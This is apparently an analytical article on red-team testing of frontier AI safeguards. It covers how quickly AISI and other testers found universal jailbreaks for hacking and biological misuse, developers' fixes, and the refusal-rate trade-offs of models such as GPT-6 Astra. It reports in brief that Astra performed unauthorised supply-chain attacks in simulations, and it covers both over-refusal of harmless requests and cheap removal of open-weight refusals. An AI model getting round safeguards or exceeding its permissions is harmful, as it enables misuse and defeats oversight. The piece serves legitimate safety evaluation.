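| Recent model from a weakly defended developer | Biological | About 30 minutes |
| Recent model from a well-defended developer | Biological | About 5 hours |
| One model, tested on two kinds of misuse | Biological | About 5 hours |
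| | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Hacking | Often "within hours" |

### Whether safeguards became forty times better

The rise from 10 minutes to more than seven hours is roughly fortyfold, but it comes from comparing only two systems. The testers had to invent an attack for the later system, but they broke the earlier one with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes is mostly the time it takes to find and apply a known method.

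AISI also doesn't say whether the same company made both systems. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the rise as a change between model generations, which suggests a single developer but doesn't confirm it. Safeguards differ widely between developers. If the earlier system came from a company with weak safeguards and the later one from a company with strong safeguards, a tenfold gap between the companies could account for much of the rise, and progress over time would explain only about a fourfold increase.

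On the other hand, the comparison may understate how much the safeguards improved, because the testers had six more months of practice before they attacked the later system, and better attackers beat safeguards faster. Davies said that whenever defenders make progress, the team comes up with more sophisticated attacks. The best biological safeguards very probably became much harder to beat, but the fortyfold figure is not a reliable measure of the rate of progress.

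An attack that takes longer to develop requires more effort from attackers, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. But seven hours is only the time needed to develop the attack the first time, and someone who copies it may need ten minutes. Attacking the system stays difficult only if the developer notices the attack and blocks it, so that attackers have to start again.

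The times also don't measure protection in areas the team didn't test, and they varied widely across the areas it did. The model that took five hours to break for biological misuse took ten minutes for other harms. AISI explains that some classifiers cover only one kind of misuse, and that it is easier to block requests that few people have a good reason to make. Even within one category, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters around it.

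AISI argues that imperfect safeguards are still worth having because they delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. The delay is limited, though. AISI estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

The results help to rule out the explanation that safeguards improved simply because smarter models are harder to fool. In data from a public contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that safeguards improve mainly when companies spend effort on them. That is plausible, but the weak correlation doesn't show what caused the improvement, and the contest didn't measure how much effort each company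 made.

### What developers changed after AISI's reports

OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.5 that AISI had found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards. But AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked, because OpenAI had given it a version with a configuration problem.

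AISI and OpenAI tested and repaired GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, which appeared to leave the model as capable as before on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI states that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks AISI reported. It makes a stronger claim about the findings of four private testing companies, saying it had mitigated all of them. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

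Tests of GPT-5.6 show that blocking a known attack isn't enough. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10% of tasks in a hacking benchmark. After OpenAI added further protections, the same attack succeeded on none. Yet AISI's testers, who were free to look for new attacks, kept getting past the safeguards.

OpenAI gave the testers help that a criminal wouldn't have. It let them read its monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and immediately showed them how its classifiers had labelled each attempt. This may partly explain why the nonprofit FAR.AI reached a more favourable result later that month. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 that would cost an attacker less than an estimated $14,000. OpenAI's repairs may also have contributed to the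 better result.

AISI has also worked with Anthropic. Davies described finding and reporting attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and helping to fix the weaknesses they exploited. In its review of 2025, AISI said its biological testing with the two companies had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

These accounts connect testing to repairs more clearly than most published research on chatbots. OpenAI names the tester, describes the finding and says it changed the system in response, but the accounts do not include a successful retest by AISI.

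The section on jailbreak testing in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention AISI. It reports that four private companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. That is encouraging, since private testers had found flaws in GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had changed its criteria, and the result doesn't come from AISI, which had broken through the safeguards in every earlier test.

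OpenAI also retried older jailbreaks on Astra and says that hacking jailbreaks from earlier reports no longer produced qualifying exploits on its benchmark. If those jailbreaks included AISI's, this is the best evidence so far that AISI's private reports led to lasting fixes, although OpenAI ran the retest itself.

### What the public learns from private testing

Private testing has a large advantage in timing because it can happen before a model's general release, while outside researchers usually have to wait until the model is out. AISI could report flaws in GPT-5.6 early enough to give OpenAI a chance to respond before most customers had the model.

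OpenAI published a short account of those tests on launch day, without the number of rounds or a precise time for any of them. The public didn't get results for the systems in the Trends Report until December 2025, and AISI didn't name the systems. AISI says the report is meant to illustrate broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers. A hospital choosing a chatbot therefore can't tell which one's safeguards were broken in 10 minutes, and the company that made it faces little pressure from customers.

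There is good reason to withhold the name while the flaw remains open, but less once the company has fixed it or replaced the model. FAR.AI published names, as the Gender Shades audit had, and identified Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the models it broke cheaply.

AISI does name models in other kinds of research. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares three OpenAI models on a simulated company network. But AISI ran both sets of tests with hacking safeguards switched off, so they measure what the models would do without that protection.

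AISI doesn't appear to have updated its safeguard timings since December 2025. It may also need to stop measuring in hours of expert work, because in February 2026 it announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. When software does much of the searching, expert hours are a poor guide to the cost of an attack. An estimate in dollars, like FAR.AI's, can include spending on both people and computing.

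The series also depends on companies' consent. AISI announced an agreement with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers safeguard testing, but a company can decline, as Anthropic did in September, perhaps when its results would be most interesting. Even a company that takes part can release a model whose safeguards AISI has broken in every round, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Public criticism might not have changed that decision, but it would have given customers more warning.

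### Giving successive models the same test

A researcher can give each new model the same requests instead of timing testers whose skills keep improving. OpenAI has done this with a set of biology questions. The table shows the share of the most dangerous requests that each model handled safely and the share of harmless ones it didn't refuse. The scores cover only the model's own refusals, not the filters around it.

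| Model | Dangerous requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.8% |

The figures come from two system cards, and the scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are identical in both, which suggests that OpenAI kept the test the same. Progress was uneven. GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused about 30% of the harmless requests. The next two models refused far fewer harmless requests but were slightly less safe. Astra was then clearly safer and slightly less helpful. OpenAI doesn't give the number of questions alongside these scores, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

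OpenAI's tests with known jailbreaks are harder to interpret. Two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card use prompts designed to beat earlier models, which OpenAI acknowledges lowers those models' scores.

Testing models on prompts that an older model failed can make a newer model look much safer. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a random 5% of prompts, independently of each other. A test made only of the older model's failures would give the older model a score of zero and the newer one about 95%. OpenAI took half its prompts from an attacking program that it hadn't used to create training data. This reduces the risk that Astra had already learned the attacks, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.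 Astra's improvement against attackers that adapt to its answers is better evidence than this comparison.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, ran its own test, BioTIER, on two successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the test, which mixes benign, dual-use and high-risk questions. With its safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and Astra refused 82.9%. The share of benign requests answered fell from 99% to 95.3%.

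Astra let through about half as many harmful requests but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many of each kind people send. If one biology request in 1,000 were harmful, then among 100,000 requests Astra would block about 17 more harmful ones and nearly 3,700 more harmless ones. Everyday questions are probably easier to classify than SecureBio's, so Astra may refuse far fewer harmless ones in practice. The extra refusals may still be justified when the harmful questions could help start an epidemic.

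These tests consistently show that Astra's safeguards are stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but not that each new model is safer than the last. AISI broke the hacking safeguards of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 within hours, and campaigners comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o couldn't show a reliable difference.

The choice of test can also change the result. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models against the same attacks in its study *Proprietary Problems*. When the attacker had only one message, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 failed 2.7%. In longer conversations, the rates were 11.2% and 24.7%. Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in long conversations was about 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on. A researcher who compares two versions of a model without checking such settings could mistake a change of setting for a better safeguard.

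A large public test would make later comparisons easier. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) applies four families of automated attack to Claude Opus 4.8 and the newer Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, enough to detect small changes in a low failure rate. The attack software is open source, so other researchers can run it, along with some new attacks, on Anthropic's next model.
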